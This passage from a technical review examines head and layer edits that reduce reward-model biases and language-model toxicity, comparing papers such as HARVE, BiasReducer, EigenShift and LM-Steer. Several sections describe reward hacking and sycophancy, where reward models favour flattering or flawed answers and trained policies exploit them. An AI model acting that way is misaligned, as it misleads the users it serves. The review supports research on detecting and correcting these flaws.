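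Fein and colleagues found signs of such extra directions. They trained a linear classifier to tell verbose answers from concise ones using h, removed the direction it had found, and trained a second classifier. They measured each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random verbose answer above a random concise one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, this probability fell from 0.996 to 0.509 after the removal, so one direction held nearly all the linear information about length. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770. A head edit could remove several directions in that model, but each removal risks losing some of the quality signal.

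Zhao and colleagues instead retrain the reward model so that its scores no longer correlate with the fitted curve, updating the curve during training. With a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% when the preferred response was longer and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% when it was shorter. ODIN, which penalises only a straight-line relationship, scored 78.6% and 59.5% on the same data. Overall accuracy was about 70% for all three models. Fitting the curve seems to remove more of the bias, although Zhao and colleagues note that people may have good reasons to prefer detailed answers, in which case equal accuracy in the two cases would be the wrong target.

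### Bias signals in early layers

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for the source of such biases in two reward models, GRM (2 billion parameters) and FsfairX (7 billion). They identified the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with five surface properties: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and word overlap between prompt and response. Most of these neurons were in the early layers. The one clear exception was the neurons for overlap in FsfairX.

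Editing the head may still correct a bias that begins in an early layer. If the later layers only pass along a signal such as length, it arrives in h as a separate direction, and removing that direction from the head cancels its effect. But the later layers may also use the signal when they process the content, for example by giving less weight to factual errors in a well-formatted answer. The bias would then be part of the quality signal in h, and no head edit could recover the score the network would have given without it.

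The correlations don't show which of these happens, since a neuron can track length without affecting the reward. Shinoda and colleagues therefore held the selected neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. This had little effect on accuracy. When the preferred response was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%. Subtracting a length penalty from the final reward raised it to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5% when the preferred response was longer.

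The neuron edit did better when Shinoda and colleagues used the reward models to label training data for a language model. With labels from the edited GRM, Llama-3-8B's win rate against a reference model rose from 47.5% to 50.1%, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%. The length penalty raised the length-adjusted rate further, to 44.5%, but lowered the unadjusted rate to 40.2%.

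## Sycophancy and other exploitable flaws in reward models

A reward model is sycophantic if it gives higher scores to responses that agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Sycophancy is harder to correct than a bonus for length, because a good answer does agree with the user when the user is right. Three papers from 2026 report head edits aimed at sycophancy and seem to disagree about whether such edits work.

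### Agreement with right and wrong users

Fein and colleagues added a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X", to questions with several possible answers and measured how often each of five reward models favoured the suggested answer. They kept only questions whose answers the model had ranked correctly without the suggestion, so uncertainty about the answer could not justify favouring a wrong suggestion. The models favoured wrong suggestions between 23.7% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63.3% (DeBERTa) of the time, and correct suggestions between 60.2% and 99.6% of the time.

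Fein and colleagues found a direction for agreement by comparing h for responses that repeated the user's suggestion with h for responses that gave another answer. They then removed this direction completely. The table shows how often each model agreed with the user before and after the edit, in percent, as a simple average over four sets of questions. The "wrong user" columns cover questions that the model gets right on its own, and the "right user" columns cover those it gets wrong, where a suggestion could help.

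| Reward model | Wrong user, before | Wrong user, after | Right user, before | Right user, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 | 64.4 | 43.5 | 29.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 | 34.8 | 47.3 | 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 | 18.3 | 43.6 | 25.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 24.5 | 39.2 | 26.5 |

Agreement with users who were wrong fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, but agreement with users who were right also fell in 18. No combination improved both rates. The worst case was AllenAI-Llama-8B on maths, where agreement with wrong users rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and agreement with right users fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

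After the edit, the models agreed with correct users at close to the 25% rate expected from guessing among four options, so correct suggestions gave them almost no help. Incorrect users kept most of their influence, especially over DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama-8B. If agreement had only added a fixed bonus to the score along one direction, removing that direction should have stopped both effects. This may be because, as with position, the user's suggestion also changes how the lower layers assess each answer.

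The edit may still be worthwhile for some models. Suppose that Skywork-Qwen-8B ranks 80% of questions correctly on its own and that users are right half the time, independently of the model. The user is wrong and the model is right on 40% of questions, and the edit prevents about 7.5 errors per hundred of these, which raises overall accuracy by 3.0 points. The user is right and the model is wrong on another 10%, and the edit causes about 18 errors per hundred of these, which lowers overall accuracy by 1.8 points. A less accurate model or better-informed users could turn the net gain into a loss. The calculation also leaves out questions on which the user and the model are both right, because Fein and colleagues give no results for these after the edit.

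A better edit would penalise agreement with false claims but not with true ones. To test whether h allows this, Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on h to tell the two kinds of agreement apart. Given a random example of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly with a probability of 0.49 to 0.61 in four of the models, where guessing gives 0.5. The probability was 0.77 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, which was also the least sycophantic model.

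In the other four models, the classifier scored near chance, giving little sign of the separate direction that a linear head would need to reward agreement only when the claim is true. But these scores may understate what a head could do, because the classifier had to sort agreements from many different questions with a single threshold, while a reward model only has to rank responses to the same prompt.

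### Preferences for particular models' writing styles

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favour text that resembles the output of certain language models. For each language model m, they calculated

s = log P(response | prompt) / number of bytes in the response

where P is the probability that m assigns to the response. They then subtracted the median s of the other language models, so a high result means that m finds the text unusually natural compared with its peers. Finally, they measured the rank correlation between this quantity and the reward.

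The test covered 4,800 responses and ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The correlations between reward scores and how typical the text was of a given language model averaged only about 0.1 in size, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. This wasn't simply because the reward models scored text typical of their base models more highly. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores had the strongest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's style but a correlation of −0.05 with the style of its base model, Qwen3-0.6B. The correlations don't control for quality, so some of them may arise because text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tends to be better.

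Fein and colleagues argue that a simple linear correction cannot work for style because style is entangled with content and depends on the prompt, but they did not report trying one. Their measurements leave room for doubt. A linear classifier could detect style from h with a score between 0.66 and 0.85, and after they removed its direction, a second classifier scored only 0.53 to 0.62. In DeBERTa, the score for position, which they class as correctable, fell similarly from 0.65 to 0.52.

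### Removing several flaws at once with HARVE

In the paper that introduces HARVE, Liu, Bo and colleagues report much better results from editing the reward head. They first built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of responses, one good and one flawed. Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the good responses, and a language model rewrote each one to add a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. The flaws include invented court cases and missing parts of a legal test. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark and cover general requests.

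The eight reward models tested preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, but some did far worse on particular flaws. For example, GRM-Llama-3B preferred the good response only 21.4% of the time when the flawed one left out appropriate caveats.

HARVE edits a reward model in five steps:

1. Use a small training set to find the three or four professional-domain flaws that the model handles worst.
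2. For each of these flaws, keep only the pairs that fool the model, meaning that the flawed response scores higher.
3. In each of these pairs, subtract h for the good response from h for the flawed one. Average the differences and scale the result to length 1.
4. Find perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space as the directions from step 3, and make them the columns of a matrix U. The matrix P = UUᵀ then projects any vector onto this space.
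5. Replace the reward head w with w − αPw, where α is the strength of the edit.

The second step matters because a reward model usually penalises some flawed responses correctly. When Liu, Bo and colleagues used all the training pairs, the average cosine between w and the resulting directions was −0.05, and removing those directions could have removed useful penalties. When they used only the pairs that fooled the model, the average cosine rose to 0.24. It has to be positive in this case, since w·(difference in h) is positive in every such pair. The drawback is that few examples remain. Each flaw had about 20 training pairs, of which an average of nine, and in some cases only three, fooled the model.

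The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the good response, before and after the edit. "Sycophantic" is one of the benchmark's five categories, and some of its pairs also count as targeted or untargeted.

| Reward model | Strength α | Targeted flaws | Untargeted flaws | Sycophantic category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 82.9 → 92.4 |
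| InternLM2-1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 63.3 → 83.8 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 64.8 → 89.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 81.9 → 96.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 78.6 → 87.6 |
| FsfairX-8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 74.3 → 86.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (older version) | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 85.7 → 96.2 |
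| InternLM2-20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 82.9 → 89.1 |

Liu, Bo and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points on targeted flaws, although their results for the individual models average 24.0. They also write that performance on untargeted flaws improved in all eight models, when it fell slightly in three of them.

Liu, Bo and colleagues then tested whether the edit mainly removes a general preference for polished writing. They estimated a style direction by comparing long and short good responses, then split each flaw's direction into a part along the style direction and a perpendicular remainder. Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, while removing only the remainders raised it by 5.3 points and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. They conclude that reward hacking arises from directions that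 interact.

A simpler explanation is that accuracy measures only which response scores higher. Suppose a flawed response leads by 4 points, 2 from style and 2 from the remainder. Removing either part leaves it 2 points ahead, so accuracy doesn't change. Removing both produces a tie, and a slightly stronger edit puts the good response ahead. The effects on the score must add up because the head is linear.

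### BiasReducer's edits for each dataset

HARVE needs examples of each flaw. BiasReducer, by Liu, Miao and colleagues, instead uses edits prepared in advance for seven attributes and selects among them for each new dataset. The attributes are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

The method first trains a small encoder on differences in h between preferred and rejected responses. The encoder converts each difference into a list of numbers, reserving one number, z, for each attribute. Training ties each z to measurements of the text, such as word count, so that it represents its attribute. For every attribute except hedging, training also uses rewritten responses in which the attribute is stronger or weaker.

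The direction for an attribute is its covariance with the hidden state, C = Cov(h, z), calculated over ordinary responses. The edited head is

w' = w − λ [(w·C)/(C·C)] C

where λ is the strength. With λ = 1, w'·C is zero. Since the covariance between the new reward w'·h and z equals w'·C, the reward is then uncorrelated with the attribute on the data used to estimate C. This is close to LEACE, but without the rescaling of h.

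Liu, Miao and colleagues choose λ separately for each attribute, from values between 0.125 and 2. They take the value that changes the rewards most while lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by no more than two percentage points.

For a new dataset, they rank the attributes by how strongly the original reward varies with z and by how much each edit would change the rewards. They add the two ranks and apply up to four edits, starting with the attribute with the lowest total. This step uses the responses and their scores but not the preference labels.

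Across five reward models, average accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points on RM-Bench-Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. A single edit raised accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points respectively. These gains fell to about half a point on each benchmark when Liu, Miao and colleagues used the encoder's own direction for each attribute instead of the covariance, so a direction that represents an attribute well may have little effect on the reward.

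### Whether the results conflict

The three papers use "sycophancy" differently. HARVE's sycophantic category combines reasoning that favours the user's preferred outcome, disclaimers in place of an answer, and missing caveats. Only the first resembles the test by Fein and colleagues. HARVE targeted missing caveats in all eight models, but targeted reasoning that favoured the user's preferred outcome in only two.

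Most of the improvement in GRM-Llama-3B's sycophantic score must have come from caveats. The model already preferred the good response in 74.3% of pairs with user-aligned reasoning and 98.6% of pairs with disclaimers. Even with perfect scores on both, accuracy on missing caveats would have had to rise from 21.4% to at least 68% to bring the category's average from 64.8% to 89.5%. Fein and colleagues also found that a head edit can reduce a penalty for hedging.

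One model, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, appears in both papers. It favored wrong users' answers 43.1% of the time in the test by Fein and colleagues, but before any edit it rejected user-aligned reasoning in 94.3% of pairs on RewardHackBench. A model can evidently do well on one test and badly on the other, so an improvement on RewardHackBench is weak evidence of whether a model will favor a user's wrong answer.

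BiasReducer's definition is closer, since it covers agreeing with or deferring to the user. But its sycophancy edit seems to affect more than sycophancy. Used alone, it raised GRM-8B's accuracy by 11.5 points on Arena-StyleConflict, which tests preferences about length and formatting. The same kind of edit lowered RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy by 0.7 to 1.4 points on all three benchmarks.

Neither HARVE nor BiasReducer was tested to see whether it reduces agreement with users who are right, the main drawback that Fein and colleagues found. In RewardHackBench's pairs with user-aligned reasoning, the response that favours the user is always the flawed one, so a head that penalised every response favouring the user would score perfectly on these pairs. Likewise, a head that always gave a higher score to the response with more caveats would get every pair with missing caveats right.

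This gap matters more because of the strengths involved. After HARVE's edit, the head's weight along any direction v in the edited space is

w'·v = (1 − α)(w·v)

HARVE's eight chosen strengths are all above 1, which reverses the preference. For RM-Mistral-7B, a strength of 2.5 turns a 4-point advantage for flawed responses into a 6-point penalty. BiasReducer also allows strengths above 1, up to 2, while Fein and colleagues used exactly 1 for sycophancy.

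Reversal is reasonable for a flaw such as an invented court case, which a reward model should penalise, but risky for agreement or hedging, which are sometimes appropriate. In the earlier experiment with stated confidence, a strength of 1.5 left the newer models' preferences almost unrelated to whether they were right.

Some scores fell after HARVE's edits. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a general benchmark for reward models, GRM-Llama-3B's accuracy on maths fell from 36.2% to 28.9%, and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's accuracy on code fell from 44.2% to 37.1%. Average accuracy on this benchmark rose in seven of the eight models, but Liu, Bo and colleagues had also used it to choose the strength of the edits.

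The results are therefore compatible. Head edits can correct many flaws that are nearly always bad, along with some excessive penalties on caveats. There is much weaker evidence that they can reduce agreement with users who are wrong while preserving agreement with users who are right. Researchers could test this directly by running HARVE's and BiasReducer's edited heads on the questions used by Fein and colleagues, with both right and wrong suggestions.

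### Repairs inside the network

RM-Bench shows why a benchmark needs to test both directions of a preference. The better response has plainer formatting than the worse one in its hard comparisons, richer formatting in its easy comparisons, and the same style in its normal comparisons. HARVE and BiasReducer report only hard results. Arena-StyleConflict has the same limitation because it keeps only pairs in which people preferred the response that was shorter and had no more formatting.

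Sun, Yu and colleagues (*SteerRM*, 2026) report all three for a repair below the head. They wrote 500 responses with and without Markdown formatting (symbols for headings, lists and bold text) and ran them through a reward model. They then used sparse autoencoders, trained earlier on the underlying language model, to find features in the first ten layers that formatting activated strongly and consistently. They set the top ten features to zero whenever the model scored a response.

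A simpler method, used for comparison, subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain text from the hidden states at the edited layers. The table shows accuracy in percent for an older Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters.

| Version | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Average difference subtracted | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |
| Selected features set to zero | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |

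On the hard comparisons alone, subtracting the average difference looks like an improvement of 34 points. The other two columns show that it mostly replaced a preference for formatting with a preference against it, and damaged the model's judgement of content. A benchmark that tests for a bias in only one direction can therefore reward overcorrection. The subtraction was not a head edit, since subtracting a fixed vector from the final hidden state would only shift the bias term and leave rankings unchanged.

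Across six reward models, setting the selected features to zero raised average accuracy by 7.3 points on hard comparisons but lowered it by 5.1 points on easy ones and 1.0 point on normal ones. Some loss on easy comparisons is expected because formatting had helped the models get them right. In a small test, adding polite phrases to the worse responses lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the repair raised it to 66.0%.

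Sun and colleagues found most of the formatting features in the first few layers, before the network has fully combined formatting with meaning. Repairing those layers can stop formatting from influencing later judgements of content, which a head edit can't do. The same approach may not work for sycophancy, because early layers can detect Markdown from its visible markers, but recognising harmful agreement requires knowing whether the user's claim is true.

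Retraining can change what h contains. ODIN, for example, trained all the layers to separate length from quality. For sycophancy, the equivalent would be to train the network to represent an answer's correctness independently of whether the user suggested it. In principle, this could help the models in which a linear classifier can barely distinguish agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones.

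Ordinary fine-tuning gave mixed results in comparisons with head edits. Liu, Bo and colleagues fine-tuned the layers below the head on RewardHackBench's training pairs mixed with general preference data. Their better version raised accuracy on targeted flaws by about 7 points on average, far less than HARVE did, but the training was light, with 157 benchmark pairs and fewer than 200 updates. Liu, Miao and colleagues found that a fine-tuning method called RRM gained less than BiasReducer on average. But on JudgeBiasBench, RRM did better for two of the five reward models, reaching 78.4% for GRM-8B compared with BiasReducer's 74.7%.

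### What happens when a policy trains on the edited rewards

Fixed pairs of responses can only test for flaws that their creators thought of, whereas a policy in training may find others.

Of the three papers on head edits, only the BiasReducer paper reports training policies. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small language models with rewards from the original or the edited RM-Mistral-7B. After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the models' answers to 100 new prompts. It counted an answer as sycophantic if it flattered the user or endorsed a wrong or unsupported belief.

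| Policy | Reward model | Sycophantic answers | Needlessly long answers | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 6% | 53% | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 8% | 74% | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4% | 58% | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 6% | 66% | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 11% | 70% | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 3% | 55% | 4.01 |

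The reduction in needless length is clear. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker, because the differences amount to four answers in one policy and eight in the other. Which edit caused them is also uncertain, because BiasReducer can combine up to four edits and the sycophancy edit alone had made this reward model less accurate on every benchmark. The evaluation did not measure whether the policies became less willing to agree with users who were right.

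The edited rewards may also have encouraged other faults. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues had found that a policy trained with a length penalty became overconfident, so overconfidence is worth checking for after an edit that discourages length. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether answers were more confident than their evidence allowed, but Liu, Miao and colleagues do not report the results.

If a policy learns to exploit a new flaw, developers could collect examples of the new behaviour, edit the head again and continue. This would be quick, because HARVE needs only about 20 pairs for each flaw and no retraining. But each edit would leave the representation unchanged and could remove more of the signal for quality along with the flaw. HARVE's experiments removed at most four directions and did not train a policy, so they don't show how many edits a reward model could undergo before it stopped working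 well.

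## Toxic text: editing a language model's output layer

A reward head gives one number to a whole response, whereas a language model's output layer scores every possible next token. Language models learn insults and slurs from their training text and sometimes produce them even after harmless prompts. Every word they write depends on the output layer, so researchers have tried to suppress toxic text there.

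### From the final hidden state to the next word

The output layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. In LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta, it has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers. If e_v is the row for token v, that token's logit is e_v·h. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(e_v·h) / Σ exp(e_u·h)

The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, so lowering the logit of an insult makes every other token more likely, in proportion to how likely it already was. If the next most likely token is another insult, that token's probability increases the most.

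Most language models also normalise the hidden state just before the output layer, and an edit to the state has a different effect before this step than after it. Suppose the state is (3, 4) and normalisation scales it to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8). Setting the first entry to zero after normalisation leaves (0, 0.8). Setting it to zero before normalisation leaves (0, 4), which normalises to (0, 1), so the second entry is 1 instead of 0.8. Only the edit after normalisation is equivalent to a fixed change in W.

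Many models use one matrix both to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Editing that matrix also changes the input embeddings, and therefore h, the vector passed to the output layer. To edit only the output layer, a developer has to give it its own copy of the matrix or apply the change to h instead.

### LM-Steer

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, presented an early edit of this kind, called LM-Steer. It replaces each row e_v with

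e_v + εMe_v

where M is a square matrix and ε is a number that works as a dial. Han and colleagues froze the model and trained only M, using online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. With ε at a small positive value, training makes the non-toxic comments more likely. With ε at the matching negative value, it makes the toxic ones more likely. For GPT-2 Large, whose h has 1,280 entries, M contains about 1.6 million numbers, or 0.2% of the size of the model.

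The test of the edit used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection, with 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens generated for each. Perspective, an online classifier, scored every continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the highest score for each prompt, averaged over prompts, and the probability of a score above 0.5. The last column gives the *perplexity* of the continuations under GPT-2 Large, which measures how poorly that model predicts them. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent text.

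| Method | Maximum toxicity | Probability of toxic text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, unedited | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.365 | 0.210 | 21.1 |
| DExperts (adjusts logits with two classifiers) | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |
| MuCoLa (searches for text a classifier accepts) | 0.308 | 0.088 | 29.9 |
| One learned constant per token | 0.270 | 0.154 | 18.3 |
| LM-Steer | 0.249 | 0.089 | 28.3 |

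All the methods below the first row use larger GPT-2 models, so the comparison with the unedited model is not exact. The comparison is cleaner on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, where LM-Steer lowered the probability of toxic text from 0.229 to 0.124 and left perplexity almost unchanged.

The method that adds one constant per token only shifts the bias, yet it achieved most of the reduction in maximum toxicity, so a model can largely pass this test by avoiding certain words. Human judges also saw less difference than the classifier did. They compared 50 continuations from LM-Steer with continuations from GPT-2 and rated LM-Steer's less toxic 24.5% of the time, GPT-2's less toxic 19.0% of the time, and the two equal in the remaining cases.

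Increasing ε makes the text less toxic but also less fluent. On a separate set of prompts, raising ε from 1 to 8 units cut the probability of toxic text from 0.560 to 0.118 and raised perplexity from 24.2 to 31.3. Han and colleagues chose 5 units for their main test.

### EigenShift

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Experts*, edit the output layer without training a new matrix. Their method, EigenShift, starts from the singular value decomposition of W, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

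W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_d u_d v_dᵀ

Each vᵢ is a direction of length 1 in h, at right angles to the others. Each uᵢ is a pattern of scores over the vocabulary, and the singular value σᵢ sets its strength. The output layer measures how far h points along vᵢ, multiplies the result by σᵢ and adds that amount of the pattern uᵢ to the logits. EigenShift then works as follows:

1. Generate text from the model and use a RoBERTa classifier to find the toxic tokens.
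2. Collect the hidden state just before each toxic token, along with hidden states from non-toxic text.
3. For each direction, calculate Δᵢ, the average of vᵢ·h over the toxic states minus its average over the non-toxic ones.
4. Select the k directions with the highest Δᵢ and multiply their singular values by a number α below 1.

In the main experiment on LLaMA-2 7B, α was 0 and k was 1,024, so the edit completely removed a quarter of the 4,096 directions. The share of toxic continuations fell from 11.13% to 4.71%, a drop of 58%. Perplexity, measured this time on English Wikipedia, rose from 6.23 to 9.84, which Shaik and colleagues report as an increase of 3.62. The table includes their results for eight other models.

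| Model | Toxicity before (%) | Toxicity after (%) | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 11.13 | 4.71 | 6.23 | 9.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.89 | 4.65 | 6.26 | 9.89 |
| MPT-7B | 11.13 | 2.33 | 6.80 | 6.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.74 | 3.24 | 8.99 | 9.33 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.80 | 8.01 | 22.14 | 21.97 |
| LLaMA-13B | 9.99 | 3.89 | 5.69 | 7.83 |
| Falcon-30B | 11.10 | 4.39 | 7.29 | 8.37 |
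| Mixtral 8×7B | 10.85 | 4.38 | 4.93 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-70B | 11.20 | 5.50 | 4.49 | 4.70 |

Toxicity fell by at least half in every model except GPT-2 XL, where the edit had little effect. The increase in perplexity ranged from about 1% in MPT-7B and Mixtral to 58% in LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral-7B.

Part of the 58% drop in toxicity may not come from the edit. When Shaik and colleagues weakened only five directions in LLaMA-2 7B, each by a tenth, perplexity didn't change but measured toxicity fell from 11.13% to 9.28%. Removing 410 directions completely lowered it to 9.21%. Such different edits should not have nearly the same effect, so the 11.13% baseline was probably high by chance or measured differently. Compared with a baseline of about 9.3%, the main edit roughly halved toxicity.

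The method may need so many directions because it takes them from a decomposition of W, which does nothing to align any vᵢ with toxicity. A toxic direction can therefore be spread thinly over hundreds of them. The ranking is also flawed because the published procedure selects only the highest values of Δᵢ, although a large negative value is just as informative as a large positive one. Reversing the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves W unchanged but reverses the sign of Δᵢ.

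### The combined score and the toxicity detectors

Shaik and colleagues rank methods by a single number, the harmonic mean of toxicity reduction and perplexity preservation:

TPH = 2TF / (T + F), where F = 1/(1 + |P|)

T is the fraction by which toxicity falls and P is the fractional change in perplexity. For LLaMA-2 7B, T is 0.58 and F is 1/1.58 = 0.63, so the score is about 0.60. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) introduced the main competing method, AurA, which weakens individual neurons in proportion to how well they distinguish toxic sentences. AurA reduced toxicity further, to 3.59%, but tripled perplexity and scored 0.44.

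The score penalises methods that reduce toxicity by producing gibberish. But it gives the same proportional loss of fluency the same weight in every application, and because it takes an absolute value, it also penalises improvements in perplexity.

The paper also misreports AurA's score on MPT-7B. It lists a 99.75% reduction in toxicity and a score of 0.94, ahead of EigenShift's 0.88. AurA reduced toxicity from 11.13% to 2.83%, a 75% reduction, which gives a score of 0.81. With this correction, EigenShift scores higher than AurA on all five models in that comparison.

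Shaik and colleagues also measured how well parts of a network detect toxicity. They used AUROC, the probability of ranking a random toxic example above a random non-toxic one, so 50% is chance. Single neurons averaged about 55% on English comments, and whole layers reached only about 63%. For the layer figure, they sorted each layer's states into two clusters without using the toxicity labels, then checked how well the clusters matched the labels. A trained linear probe might do much better.

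EigenShift doesn't use these detectors, so their weakness doesn't limit the edit. Their weakness does, however, leave little support for the paper's argument that detecting and generating toxicity occupy separate subspaces of the output layer. Whether or not those subspaces are separate, editing the output layer preserves detection because it leaves every hidden state for a given text unchanged.

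### One linear map for every context

LM-Steer changes the rows of W and EigenShift changes its singular values, but both are equivalent to multiplying h by a fixed matrix. For LM-Steer, the new logit of token v is

(e_v + εMe_v)·h = e_v·(h + εMᵀh)

For EigenShift, let P be the sum of vᵢvᵢᵀ over the selected directions. Because WP contains exactly the selected pieces of W, the new matrix is

W' = W − (1 − α)WP, so W'h = W(h − (1 − α)Ph)

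When α = 0, this is null-space projection applied to many directions at once. Both methods make only restricted changes to the output layer, which could instead be trained to copy a safer model's word choices.

LM-Steer's fixed map can have different effects in different contexts because h differs, which is an advantage over adding one constant per token. But the change in each logit has to be a linear function of h, which excludes many sensible rules. Suppose one entry of h is 1 when the context calls for an insult, another is 1 inside a quotation, and both are otherwise 0. To discourage attacks, the edit lowers an insult's logit by 4 when the first entry is 1. To leave quoted insults alone, it then has to add 4 when the second entry is 1, which also raises the insult's logit by 4 in a harmless quotation. The edit can avoid that side effect only if an earlier layer has already stored "insult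 outside a quotation" along a separate direction.

Han and colleagues prove that, for any two distributions over texts of limited length, some LM-Steer can turn one into the other. However, they also choose h in the proof and give it a separate entry for every possible sequence of tokens, so the result does not apply to a trained model whose h is already fixed.

A switch that applies the edit only when needed can partly overcome the limit. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) weaken toxic directions in the final hidden state h, and note that this amounts to a restricted edit of the output layer. They also test a switched version, which acts only when a classifier predicts from h that the next token will be toxic. On Mistral-7B, the constant edit lowered average toxicity from 50.4% to 31.4% and raised perplexity from 7.7 to 9.2. The switched edit lowered toxicity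 further, to 28.6%, and raised perplexity only to 8.6. Like SpuFix, the switch makes the output a nonlinear function of h. However, its classifier predicts whether a word will be toxic, not whether it is appropriate.

### Quoting, reporting and discussing toxic speech

A novelist, a court reporter or someone answering a racist claim may have good reason to repeat offensive words. Philosophers distinguish *using* words from *mentioning* them, and toxicity classifiers often miss the difference. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on replies that mention hateful claims to rebut them, in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies as hateful, and GPT-4 flagged 9%.

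Classifier mistakes can affect both the edit and its evaluation. If a classifier labels quoted slurs as toxic, the directions estimated from its labels will partly reflect quotation. If an edited model stops quoting offensive claims when it rebuts them, its toxicity score may improve.

Neither Han and colleagues nor Shaik and colleagues measured how well their edited models quote, report or discuss toxic speech. The closest evidence is one example from Shaik and colleagues. Given the start of a news item about an alleged ringleader, the original model wrote that the men had allegedly raped a girl. With EigenShift, it wrote that they were allegedly involved in her "assault". Shaik and colleagues count this as a success because the new word is more neutral, but the original sentence reported a crime without insulting anyone, and the replacement is less precise.

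An edit can also remove an offensive word and leave the insult. In one example from Singh and colleagues, the prompt ends by calling someone "full of", which the original model completes with a swear word and the edited model completes with "it". The toxicity score drops almost to zero, although the accusation hasn't changed. Singh and colleagues also warn that their method may suppress language that is appropriate in context.

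Reducing toxicity may also make a model worse at harmless text about certain groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested PPLM, a method that adjusts hidden states during generation. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on ordinary non-toxic text, but by 4.3 on non-toxic text that mentions minority identities. LM-Steer, which edits the output layer instead, could have a similar effect. Han and colleagues listed the words most affected by their trained matrix. Most were insults, but the list also included "disabled", "Republicans" and "Whites". Perplexity on Wikipedia would be a poor test for this damage.

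### Removing toxic directions from inner layers

ProFS, a method from Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, edits the network below the head. It uses pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts:

1. At each of the upper layers, subtract the hidden state for the non-toxic text from the one for the toxic text.
2. Remove from each difference its component along the average non-toxic state, which mainly represents common words and punctuation.
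3. Apply singular value decomposition to the differences and keep the top directions, two for GPT-2 Medium and ten for larger models.
4. Project these directions out of the matrix through which each layer's feed-forward block writes its output.

The blocks can then no longer write along the toxic directions, but the attention units still can. ProFS derives these directions from toxic and non-toxic text rather than from W, so it needs to remove only ten, while EigenShift removes about a thousand.

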